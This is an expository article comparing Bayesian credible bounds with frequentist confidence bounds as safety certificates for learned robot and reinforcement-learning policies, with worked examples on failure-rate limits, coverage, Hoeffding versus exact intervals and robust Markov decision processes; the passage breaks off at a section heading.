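# Bayesian and frequentist safety certificates: why one is tighter, and when it can be trusted

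## What a safety certificate claims, and the two meanings of 95% confidence

A safety certificate is a statement, with a given level of confidence, that a machine which has learned how to act will break some rule no more often than a set limit. Engineers want certificates because nobody can tell how safe a trained controller is by reading it. A walking robot's controller, for example, may be a large neural network, and the practical way to learn how often it fails is to run it and count the failures. The count leaves doubt, because a bad controller can look good over a lucky series of runs. Frequentist and Bayesian methods both quantify this doubt, and both can produce a limit labelled "95%", but the 95% means something different in each. From the same test data, the Bayesian limit is often much lower, which makes it attractive, but it depends on assumptions that the frequentist limit does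 not need.

### Policies, constraints and violations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers usually model the program's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

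A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its *return* is the total reward it collects. A *constraint* is a limit that the policy must respect even if breaking it would earn more reward. For example, the policy may have to stay out of certain states or keep the average of some cost under a ceiling. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) gives the example of a Mars rover. Its engineers know how it moves but not which ground is dangerous, and they want to limit how often it visits hazardous spots. A *violation* is a run, or a stretch of operation, in which the policy breaks the constraint.

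Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, attach a typical certificate to the policies they train: with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of meeting a scenario in which the policy breaks its specification is at most ε. Here ε limits how often the policy fails, so ε = 0.01 allows one bad run in a hundred, while δ limits the probability of issuing a false certificate because the test runs happened to be misleading. Their procedure tests the policy on simulated scenarios, feeds every failure back into the training, and issues the certificate once a round of checking finds none. A certificate can also give a lower bound on the return, as theirs did for a simulated humanoid walker. The certificate holds for scenarios drawn from the simulator, and how well it applies to a physical robot depends on how good the simulator is.

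Curcio and colleagues also distinguish safe deployment, which concerns the finished policy, from safe exploration, which concerns the harm a policy may do while learning. Both need certificates, but a certificate for exploration must remain valid as the agent collects more data.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a new delivery robot is either sound and fails on one run in 100, or faulty and fails on one run in five. Factory records show that nine robots in ten are sound. This gives us the *prior*, the probability of each possibility before any testing, which is 0.9 for sound and 0.1 for faulty.

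The robot now completes four independent test runs without a failure. The *likelihood* is the probability of that result in each case, 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 if the robot is sound and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if it is faulty. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to one. The products are 0.865 and 0.041, so the *posterior* probability that the robot is sound is 0.865 / 0.906, or 95.5%.

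With θ for the unknown truth and D for the data, the general rule is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

where p(D) is the rescaling factor. Usually θ can take a whole range of values (a failure rate anywhere between 0 and 1, for instance) and the posterior is a curve over that range, but nothing else changes.

A Bayesian tester can now state, at 95% confidence, that this robot fails on at most one run in 100, but a frequentist tester with the same four clean runs cannot. She ignores the factory's records and calculates how often a faulty robot would pass the test. If she certified robots after four clean runs, she would pass 41% of the faulty ones. She needs 14 clean runs to get that figure under 5%.

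### The two guarantees

Write U(D) for the upper limit that a tester computes from the data, and θ for the true violation rate. A *confidence bound*, the frequentist kind, satisfies

$$\text{for every } \theta: \quad \Pr_{D \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big[\theta \le U(D)\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

A *credible bound*, the Bayesian kind, satisfies

$$\text{for the } D \text{ at hand}: \quad \Pr_{\theta \sim p(\cdot \mid D)}\big[\theta \le U(D)\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

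The event inside the brackets is the same in both lines, but the source of the randomness differs. In the frequentist line, the true value is fixed and the data vary, as if the tester repeated the whole test campaign many times on the same robot. The Bayesian line keeps the observed data fixed and lets the true value vary over all the values the posterior allows. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) draw the same contrast for two-sided intervals in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*.

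In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) consider reinforcement learning, where all the transition probabilities are unknown and the tester wants a lower bound on the return. They call an estimate of the return safe if it lies below the true return with probability at least 1 − δ. They note that a Bayesian treats the transition probabilities as random and conditions on the data set, while a frequentist treats the data set as random and conditions on the transition probabilities.

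*Coverage* is the fraction of repeated data sets in which a bound is correct when the truth is held fixed. A confidence bound has coverage of at least 1 − δ for every truth the assumptions allow. Writing about limits in particle physics, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, stress that coverage is a property of the technique, not of any one limit it produces. They note that an experimenter may ask for a 68% interval and get the entire physically possible range, which is certain to contain the true value. That interval helps maintain the average coverage over his own and his competitor's measurements, but this is of little use to him.

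The usual argument for requiring a guarantee to hold for every possible true value, which Heinrich and colleagues report, is that nobody knows the true value, so a method ought to work whatever it is. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for certifying black-box policies, adopts an exact interval for this reason, with coverage of at least 1 − δ for any number of test episodes and any true failure probability. Regulators often want the same kind of guarantee. In *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, Deliu and Liseo (2025) cite clinical trials under the US Food and Drug Administration, where the sponsor has to show explicit frequentist error control even if the design is Bayesian.

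A frequentist guarantee needs no prior, but it still assumes a model of the data, and "every truth" means every truth within that model. The guarantee in *CORE-RL* requires independent and identically distributed episodes, which a simulator can supply by resetting each time. This is harder on physical robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared set-ups, shared operators or continuous operation can correlate the trials.

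### Correct on average over the prior

A credible bound does have a coverage property, only a weaker one. Let C(θ) be the coverage of the bound when the truth is θ, and average it over truths drawn from the prior:

$$\int C(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = \iint \mathbf{1}[\theta \le U(D)]\; p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\; dD\, d\theta$$

$$= \int \left( \int \mathbf{1}[\theta \le U(D)]\; p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \right) p(D)\, dD \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

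The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second line follows from the first by using Bayes' rule to replace p(D | θ)p(θ) with p(θ | D)p(D). The expression in round brackets is then the posterior probability that the bound is correct. This probability is at least 1 − δ for each data set, so its average over data sets is also at least 1 − δ. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (Harris and Breheny, 2025) gives this proof for credible sets in general, and Heinrich and colleagues give a version for counting experiments.

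The identity constrains only the average over all robots, so a certificate can be much less reliable for some delivery robots than for others. Suppose the Bayesian tester certifies "at most one in 100" after four clean runs and "at most one in five" after any failure. Her statement is always true for a sound robot, but only 59% of the time for a faulty one. Nine robots in ten are sound, so the average is 95.9%, as the identity requires. A factory that ships thousands of robots and keeps accurate records might reasonably accept that average, but someone who has bought a faulty robot will care about the 59%.

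Harris and Breheny give a smoother example, an 80% credible interval based on one measurement with normally distributed error and a normal prior of the same spread centred on zero. Coverage is above 80% for true values where the prior puts most of its weight and below 80% further out. Calculating from their set-up gives coverage of about 93% at the centre of the prior and about 43% two standard deviations away.

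Such dips are common but not inevitable. The simplest problem that Heinrich and colleagues treat is a count of events with no background and a constant prior on the rate. There, the 90% Bayesian upper limits cover the true rate at least 90% of the time, whatever that rate is, and happen to match the limits from a standard frequentist construction. They call average coverage academic in this case because a constant prior over an unlimited range lets very large rates dominate the average. They warn that in other problems a 95% credible interval can have zero coverage for some true parameter values.

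They also raise an argument for accepting average coverage. The true values at which coverage dips depend on details of the experiment, such as the level of background, and those details change from one experiment to the next, so the dips might average out across many experiments. They add that most frequentists in their field do not accept this argument. It also has an obvious weakness for safety, because a robot's owner has one robot, not an ensemble of them.

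Haußmann and colleagues explain the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the prior's influence vanishes as data accumulate and credible and confidence intervals come to coincide, provided the model is correct and well-behaved. Their example is a coin that lands heads 35% of the time. After one toss the posterior is still close to the prior, while after 10,000 tosses the prior no longer matters. Four clean runs of a delivery robot are closer to the one-toss case, so the prior still matters there.

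### Two senses of "conservative", and what they cost

People call a bound conservative in two senses. One is *slack*, the distance between the bound and the truth. The other is *excess coverage*, which occurs when a tester asks for a bound that is correct 95% of the time and gets one that is correct almost always.

Users notice slack, the gap between the certified limit and the true failure rate, but it is not always anyone's fault. A policy that fails once in a thousand runs will very probably complete 50 runs without a failure. The exact 95% limit on its failure rate, by the formula in *Physical AI*, is then still 5.8%, because 50 runs carry little information about rare failures. Excess coverage is better evidence of waste, provided it is measured at the failure rate where coverage is lowest. A bound that must hold for every possible failure rate will be correct more than 95% of the time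 at most of them, and Heinrich and colleagues note that with counts, some overcoverage is unavoidable if the bound must never undercover. If coverage is far above 95% even where it is lowest, a lower limit could usually have kept the same guarantee.

In their smallest experiment, where one action leads to any of five states, Petrik and Russell compared 95% lower bounds on the action's value over 200 simulated data sets. Such bounds are allowed to fail 5% of the time. Bounds from a standard frequentist inequality failed 0% of the time, as did the tighter bounds from a Bayesian credible region. Their own Bayesian method, which fits the bound to the values that matter for the decision, gave the tightest bounds and failed about 5% of the time. They drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so the averaging identity applied, which favoured those methods.

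A bound can be valid but useless. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives the extreme example of the interval "between 0 and 1", which is correct for any success rate.

In practice, conservative safety tests often reject good policies. An operator who already has a working baseline policy will replace it only if the new policy passes a safety test. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) describes how such a test can reject a policy that beats the baseline under every plausible model of the world. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) describes how, when uncertainty about the model is large, even the baseline itself can fail the standard test of whether a policy is at least as good as the baseline. It proposes comparing the two policies under the same model each time.

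Conservatism can halt exploration when an agent is still learning. The algorithm of Zheng and Ratliff tries a new policy only if the policy meets the constraints under pessimistic estimates of every cost. At the start, those estimates may be so high that no policy qualifies. In practice, Zheng and Ratliff then keep the agent on its baseline until one does.

The remaining drawback is more testing, which is already laborious. According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 at the usual error rates. A person may have to reset the scene for each trial.

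### Where a gap between the two bounds can come from

When a credible bound comes out tighter than a confidence bound on the same data, there are four places to look.

- The prior may contain information. The factory's records saved the Bayesian tester ten clean runs out of 14.
- The frequentist bound may rest on a loose inequality. Instead of computing an exact probability, many derivations use a general-purpose limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Petrik and Russell complain that such inequalities give results too conservative to be practical.
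- The bound may have to hold for many things at once. A region that contains the true transition probabilities protects the return estimate of every possible policy simultaneously, although the operator is going to deploy one.
- The bound may have to hold at all times. Zheng and Ratliff call an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it runs meets the constraints at every time step, and they widen their intervals to allow for all those chances to be wrong.

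Only the prior is specific to the Bayesian approach. A frequentist can also tighten a certificate by replacing a loose inequality with an exact calculation, and a Bayesian who asks for protection across all policies gets a looser certificate, as happened with the credible region that had 0% failures in Petrik and Russell's experiment. Published comparisons tend to change several of these things at once, so the size of a reported gap does not by itself show how much of it is due to the prior.

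## Bounding one failure probability from test runs

The simplest certificate puts an upper limit on p, the probability that a run of one finished policy ends in failure. If the tester fixes the number of runs in advance, the limit has to hold only for that policy after the last run. Of the four sources of a gap between Bayesian and frequentist limits, only the prior and a loose inequality then remain, and the formulas are simple enough to calculate the effect of each.

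### When every run is clean

Suppose the policy fails with the same probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. It then completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The frequentist tester rules out every p for which such a clean record would have had a probability below δ. Her upper limit therefore solves

$$(1-p)^n = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

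At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3. This gives the *rule of three*: after n clean runs, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 clean runs, and certifying at most 0.1% takes 2,995.

Published limits differ slightly depending on whether they are one-sided or two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which means an upper limit of 16.8% on the failure rate, while the formula above gives 13.9%. The paper uses a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its limit solves the same equation with δ = 0.025. A safety certificate needs only the upper limit on failures, so it can use δ = 0.05.

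The Bayesian tester needs a prior over p, and the usual choice is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). The likelihood of k failures in n runs is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), so Bayes' rule only adds to the exponents, and the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). With a = 1 and no failures, the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^(n+b), and the upper limit solves

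$$(1-p)^{n+b} = \delta .$$

This is the frequentist equation with n + b in place of n, so the prior has the same effect as b extra failure-free tests. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1) and counts as one extra test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a plot of the two requirements for failure-free driving, where the curves appear to overlap but differ by a constant of one.

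Another common default is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior. Statisticians like it because it gives the same answer whether the problem is written in terms of p or, say, the odds of failure. Its limit after n clean runs is the 95% point of Beta(½, n + ½), which has no simple formula, but any statistics package can compute it.

A common choice among the loose, general-purpose inequalities is Hoeffding's, which applies to the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, then

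$$\Pr[\,p-\hat p \ge t\,] \le e^{-2nt^2}, \qquad \text{which gives the limit} \qquad p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

When no run has failed, p̂ is zero and Hoeffding's limit is just the square-root term, which shrinks much more slowly than the exact limit of roughly 3/n. Quadrupling the number of clean runs cuts the exact limit to about a quarter but only halves Hoeffding's.

### Three hundred clean runs, five limits

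Suppose a robot completes 300 runs without a failure, and the tester wants 95% confidence. The last column gives the number of failure-free runs each method needs to certify a failure rate of at most 1%.

| Method | Limit on p after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact frequentist | 0.0099 | 299 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.0099 | 298 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.0064 | 191 |
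| Bayesian, Beta(1, 700) prior | 0.0030 | 0 |
| Hoeffding | 0.071 | 14,979 |

The exact frequentist limit and the uniform-prior limit differ by about 0.00003. The uniform-prior limit is seven times tighter than Hoeffding's because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, not because the method is Bayesian. If the true failure rate were 0.071, which is Hoeffding's limit, the chance of 300 clean runs would be about three in ten billion, far below the one in 20 that the tester specified.

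Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it allows for any distribution between 0 and 1, including ones with a variance as large as 0.25. The outcomes of a policy that fails on 1% of runs have a variance of only about 0.01. Chernoff's inequality is tighter because it takes this small variance into account. When there are no failures, it reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ and gives the exact limit.

Hoeffding's inequality is easier to justify when each run produces a score instead of a pass or fail. *CORE-RL*, for example, uses it for accumulated reward and cost, whose distributions are unknown. But there are tighter options even for scores. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of rewards at once. It replaces the standard inequality for this, which has the same square-root margin as Hoeffding's, with an exact calculation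 that is always tighter, noticeably so in small samples.

The Beta(1, 700) prior accounts for the other large gap. Before the robot has run, this prior puts the failure rate below 0.0043 with 95% probability, which is already a tighter limit than 300 clean runs can support alone. The real runs only lower the limit to 0.0030. If the 700 tests in the prior represent actual clean runs of the same policy under the same conditions, nobody should object, and a frequentist who added them to the 300 would also get 0.0030. If they represent an engineer's opinion, the limit is only as reliable as that opinion, and it may lie below the true failure rate if the robot is worse than the engineer thinks.

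Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the prior. They add that people tend to choose a distribution for mathematical convenience, and that its shape can introduce assumptions nobody intended. The Jeffreys prior, for example, looks like a neutral default, but it needs a third fewer clean runs than the exact method and has lower coverage as a result. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.0065 completes 300 clean runs about 14% of the time, and each time the Jeffreys limit of 0.0064 is below the true rate. The "95%" limit therefore has only 86% coverage at that failure rate. The uniform-prior limit comes much closer to 95%, with 94.95% coverage at failure rates just above its own zero-failure limit.

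### When some of the runs fail

With k failures in n runs, the exact limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have had probability δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = \delta .$$

This is the upper end of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, and setting k = 0 gives the clean-record formula. Software usually computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, and *CORE-RL* writes it this way. The uniform-prior posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), so the two methods still differ by one clean test, however many failures there are.

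Suppose three of the 300 runs had failed. The Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior limits would both be 0.0256, the Jeffreys limit 0.0233 and Hoeffding's 0.081. The Beta(1, 700) prior would give a limit of 0.0077, which is below the observed failure rate of 0.01. This would not seem odd to a tester who trusts her 700 imaginary runs, since she counts three failures in 1,000, but it suggests to anyone else that the prior should be re-examined.

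Clopper–Pearson limits overcover, which is unavoidable because failures come in whole numbers. With 300 runs, there are only 301 possible limits, and the lowest is 0.0099. If the true failure rate is below 0.0099, every possible limit is correct and coverage is 100%. Just above 0.0099, 300 runs without a failure give a limit that is too low, and coverage drops to 95%. Coverage then climbs to about 99% as the true rate approaches 0.0157, the limit for one failure, and drops to 95% again just above it. This sawtooth pattern continues over the whole range. Each drop goes exactly to 95%, so lowering any of the 301 limits would break the guarantee at some failure rate.

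Vincent and colleagues remove the excess by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing a lower limit on the success rate. This fills in the gaps between whole numbers, so coverage is exactly 95% at every success rate other than 0% and 100%. Of all lower limits with valid coverage, theirs underestimates the true rate by the least on average. Always adding zero instead of a random number gives the Clopper–Pearson limit.

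They tested their method on a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with 50 runs in each of two unfamiliar settings. With a second red object in view, the robot succeeded four times, which gave a lower limit of 0.035 on its success rate. With other objects that were not red, it succeeded 38 times, which gave a limit of 0.641. They also calculated that with 50 runs, the average gap between the limit and the true success rate can be as large as 0.118, depending on the true rate. No valid lower limit has a smaller average gap at the rate where this maximum occurs, so this part of the gap comes from having only 50 runs.

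For each of five simulated tasks, 1,000 runs gave an estimate of the true success rate, and 100 limits were checked against it, each computed from 40 runs. Depending on the task, 90% to 97% of the limits were correct, which is roughly what one would expect from 100 repetitions of a 95% limit. Because the method is randomised, two testers with identical records can report different limits, which a regulator may find hard to accept. The advantage of randomising also shrinks as the number of runs grows.

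### What robotics researchers do with 10 or 50 trials

Robotics researchers rarely have 300 runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 to 60 trials per setting is typical, partly because large policies run slowly. At the low end, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports success rates from ten independent trials with 95% Wilson intervals. The Wilson interval is approximate but reasonably accurate in small samples. Five successes in ten trials give an interval from 0.24 to 0.76, and zero successes give an interval from 0 to 0.28. The exact two-sided interval is slightly wider, with an upper limit of 0.31 for zero successes.

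The textbook interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is a cruder and worse approximation. *CORE-RL* rejects it because its coverage falls far below 95% near 0 and 1. If no test run fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula would certify a failure rate of exactly zero. *AnyRank* (2026), which proposes a way to rank several policies, says that robotics papers still typically rely on statistics that hold only for large samples, although they often have too few test runs.

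Researchers often show the uncertainty in a single success rate with a Bayesian posterior that starts from a uniform prior. The Toyota Research Institute did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation, and plotted the full posterior for every success rate. They aimed for tasks on which policies succeed about half the time, where the uncertainty is greatest. With a uniform prior, 25 successes in 50 runs give a 95% credible interval of about 37% to 63%, and 100 in 200 give about 43% to 57%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows the same protocol.

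The uniform prior does little harm in these plots. After no successes in 50 runs, it gives an upper limit of 5.7% on the success rate, compared with 5.8% from the exact method. The prior can still make results look odd at the extremes. The Toyota team explained in a footnote that one policy's plotted success rate appears to be above zero although the policy never succeeded.

Comparing two policies takes more data than describing one. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two policies for flipping and serving a pancake. One succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%). With uniform priors, there was still a 0.11 probability that the policy with the lower score was the better one. When they repeated the calculation with the same percentages and ten times as many runs, that probability was almost zero. They therefore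 urge researchers to report the number of trials along with the percentage.

For deciding which policy is better, the Toyota team switched to frequentist tests, and to sequential ones, which let the tester check the results after each trial and stop early. An ordinary test does not allow this. Snyder and colleagues simulated a tester who applies a standard test after every trial and stops as soon as it declares a winner, and she announced false winners more often than the 5% she had allowed. (A posterior depends only on the counts, so a Bayesian's calculation stays the same however often she looks, but the coverage of her limits can still suffer.)

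Snyder and colleagues propose a method for comparing two policies. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and a total risk of error, which the method spreads evenly over the trials. After each trial, it can declare a winner only when the success counts so far would be unlikely enough if the two policies were equally good, whatever their shared success rate. Snyder and colleagues compared the method with two older sequential tests on real robots. A towel-folding policy succeeded 56% of the time early in training and 92% after more training, and all three tests found the difference within 17 to 23 trials of each version. A spill-cleaning policy succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and 7 to 14 trials of each were enough. No test could separate success rates of 59% and 68% after 100 trials of each.

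One of the older tests stays valid however many trials the tester runs. Snyder and colleagues found that this makes it noticeably worse at detecting a difference between two policies that perform similarly. Sequential testing still usually reduces the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reran the Toyota comparisons with sequential tests and found that they saved up to 50% of the hardware trials.

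Exact limits can also support a decision that one policy is not much worse than another, which a safety case often needs. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) studies how little a team of robots can communicate and still do its job. It runs a low-communication policy and a fully informed one on the same scenarios, and counts those where only one succeeds. It then computes Clopper–Pearson limits on the probabilities of a gain and a loss, and accepts the low-communication policy only if its success rate is at most five percentage points lower after allowing for uncertainty.

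The Toyota team concluded that many of the effects they measured would have been undetectable at the sample sizes usual in robotics, and that many papers may be measuring noise. Larger samples would not fix every problem, because all of these limits also assume that conditions stay the same from run to run. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the lab, the policy failed all eight new runs from the same positions. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of this would have been about one in 4,400.

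## Bounding a policy's return when transition probabilities are unknown

Counting failures can certify only a policy that someone has already run many times. An operator often wants a bound on a new policy before anyone runs it, and may have only a log of what happened under older ones. From the log she can estimate the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action) and use them to calculate the new policy's return. The estimates contain errors, and if she searches for the policy with the highest calculated return, she will tend to find one whose return the errors have inflated. Her certificate has to allow for this and cover many unknown probabilities at once, whereas counting failures involves only one.

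### The robust Markov decision process

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces each estimated distribution over next states with an *ambiguity set*, which contains every distribution that is plausible given the data. The certified lower bound for a policy is its return under the worst distributions in these sets. If the return is the probability of reaching a goal without a collision, for example, the bound is itself a safety certificate.

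To calculate it, one needs a *value function*, which gives the expected return from each state onwards. Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive, by a discount factor γ per step. The robust value function v̂ solves

$$\hat v(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} \Big[ r_{s,a} + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\hat v(s') \Big],$$

where r is the reward and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set for action a in state s. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary equation for the best policy. A computer solves both versions by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

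If the true probabilities lie in the ambiguity sets, the adversary could have picked them. Its choice is therefore at least as bad for the policy in every state, so v̂ cannot exceed the true value. If the sets contain the true probabilities with probability 1 − δ, the bound on the return holds with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability is frequentist or Bayesian, depending on how the operator built the sets.

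Most of the sets below are balls in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. This distance ranges from 0 for identical lists to 2 for lists that share no possible outcome. In a ball of radius ψ, the adversary can move up to ψ/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst.

The adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for every state and action. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for it is known, and that this separation makes it tractable. The separation also makes the bound somewhat more conservative, because the adversary can choose the worst probabilities the data allow in every state at once, while estimates from a real log will rarely be wrong in the worst direction in every state.

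### Where the 2^S term comes from

Petrik and Russell compare three ways of building the ambiguity sets. The standard frequentist one is the Hoeffding region, a ball around the observed frequencies with radius

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{S A\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of times the log records this action in this state.

The 2^S in the formula is the number of subsets of the S states. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is twice the largest error in the probability of any subset. For a fixed subset, each observation either lands in it or does not, so by Hoeffding's inequality the error exceeds ψ/2 with probability at most exp(−nψ²/2). Since the subset with the largest error isn't known beforehand, the proof adds up the failure probabilities of all 2^S subsets (a *union bound*).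 The factor SA comes from another union bound, over all state-action pairs. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ψ gives the formula.

Since ln 2^S is about 0.69 S, the number of observations needed for a given radius grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. With 50 states and 5 actions, a radius of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 8,600 observations of each action in each state, or over two million in total.

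Most of those subsets are irrelevant if we know in advance how the states rank from best to worst, as we might with stock levels or stages of a disease. The adversary then always moves probability down the ranking, so only about S subsets matter. Petrik and Russell show that S can therefore replace 2^S, which cuts the 8,600 observations to about 2,500. They use this smaller region mainly to find out how much could be gained from a better inequality.

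### Fitting the set to the posterior, then to the decision

The Bayesian credible region is also an L1 ball, centred on the posterior mean. Its radius has no formula, so Petrik and Russell find it by sampling. They draw 1,000 sets of transition probabilities from the posterior, sort them by distance from the mean, and choose the smallest radius that leaves out at most a fraction δ/(SA) of them.

That fraction can be tiny. In one of their test problems, with 20 states and 2 actions, each region may leave out only 0.25% of the posterior at 90% confidence. That is two or three draws in 1,000, so the radius depends on a few extreme draws. They assume that users can draw enough samples to make the resulting error in the radius negligible.

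Both regions protect every policy and every value function at once. Petrik and Russell's third method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), builds smaller sets by protecting only the policy that the operator deploys and the value function that goes with it:

1. Start a list with one guessed value function.
2. For each value function on the list, and each state and action, find the expected next value that the true one exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA).
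3. Build the smallest L1 ball in which the adversary can push the expected next value down to that level, for every value function on the list.
4. Solve the robust problem with these balls. If they are also large enough for the value function that comes out, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The final sets only have to make the worst case pessimistic enough for the value function in use. They need not contain the true probabilities with any particular confidence. The loop may never end, in which case Petrik and Russell use the credible region wherever the test in step 4 still fails.

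A frequentist cannot simply use the same method. A frequentist guarantee is over repeated data sets, and a value function calculated from the data changes with them, possibly in a way that is correlated with the errors in the estimates. A bound for one value function chosen in advance does not cover that case. One solution is to choose the value function using part of the logged data and calculate the limits from the rest, but this leaves less data for each step.

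### Three states and ten observations

Petrik and Russell illustrate the sets with a system of three states and one action. From the first state, the true probabilities of moving to each of the three are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The log holds ten observations, which happen to match exactly: three, two and five. The required confidence is 90%, so δ = 0.1. The Hoeffding radius is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}\ln\tfrac{3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2^3}{0.1}} = \sqrt{0.2 \times 5.48} \approx 1.05$$

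on a scale that ends at 2. The adversary can move more than half of all the probability.

The Bayesian methods use a flat Dirichlet prior. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Bayes' rule again adds the observed counts to the prior's parameters, which gives a Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior. The credible region computed from this posterior has a radius of about 0.6.

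Now suppose the third state is worth 1 and the others 0. The action's value is then the probability of reaching the third state, which is 0.5. The table gives the lower bound each method would certify if each state and action is allowed an error probability of δ/(SA) = 3.3%. It includes two frequentist bounds that, like RSVF, cover only this value function. These two bounds are valid here because the example fixes the value function in advance.

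| Method | What the bound has to cover | Certified value (truth 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding region | every value function | 0 |
| Credible region | every value function | 0.15 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | this value function | 0.09 |
| Exact frequentist (Clopper–Pearson) | this value function | 0.20 |
| Posterior percentile, as in RSVF | this value function | 0.22 |

The Hoeffding region's bound is 0, so it certifies nothing. RSVF's bound is 0.22, and the exact frequentist bound, which uses no prior, is 0.20. The flat prior therefore accounts for about 0.02 of RSVF's improvement over the Hoeffding region. The rest comes from dropping the guarantee for all value functions and from replacing a loose inequality with an exact calculation.

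Hoeffding's inequality is very loose here. With the true probabilities above, about one in 4,500 data sets of ten observations would fall outside the Hoeffding region, although the method allows one in 30.

### What the experiments separate

Petrik and Russell used a fixed value function for every method in their test with five possible next states, where RSVF was the only safe method to use its full 5% error allowance. The test therefore shows how much looser a bound becomes when it must also cover every other value function. They ran a second version with an informative prior, modelled on a shop that knows roughly how much its customers buy. The credible region was then much tighter than the Hoeffding region, and RSVF was tighter still.

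The experiments also included complete decision problems, such as RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer tries to get upstream against a current. With a flat prior and 100 repetitions, the credible region was only slightly tighter than the Hoeffding region, while RSVF was much tighter than either. RSVF and the credible region used the same posterior, so RSVF was tighter because it no longer protects every policy, not because of the prior.

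The small gap between the credible and Hoeffding regions is harder to interpret. Petrik and Russell gave the Hoeffding region an advantage by treating any transition missing from the log as impossible, which a strict guarantee would not permit. The flat prior spreads probability over every position in the river, although a swimmer can reach only the neighbouring ones. A prior that ruled out the impossible moves might have done noticeably better.

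The last problem was to control a growing pest population, with a growth model as the prior. The credible region gained from the prior, and RSVF gained more. Across these tests, the flat prior helped little, the informative priors helped a lot, and dropping the all-policies guarantee helped every time. How much dropping it helps depends on the problem, and Petrik and Russell say they could construct examples in which RSVF's advantage is as large or as small as one likes.

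None of the robust methods, including RSVF, violated its bound on RiverSwim or the pest problem, although the targets allowed violation rates of 5% and 10%. RSVF still splits δ across every state and action and assumes the worst case in all of them at once, which loosens its bound regardless of the prior. The lack of violations is also only partly reassuring, because the tests never gave the Bayesian methods a badly wrong prior.

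### Going straight to the percentile

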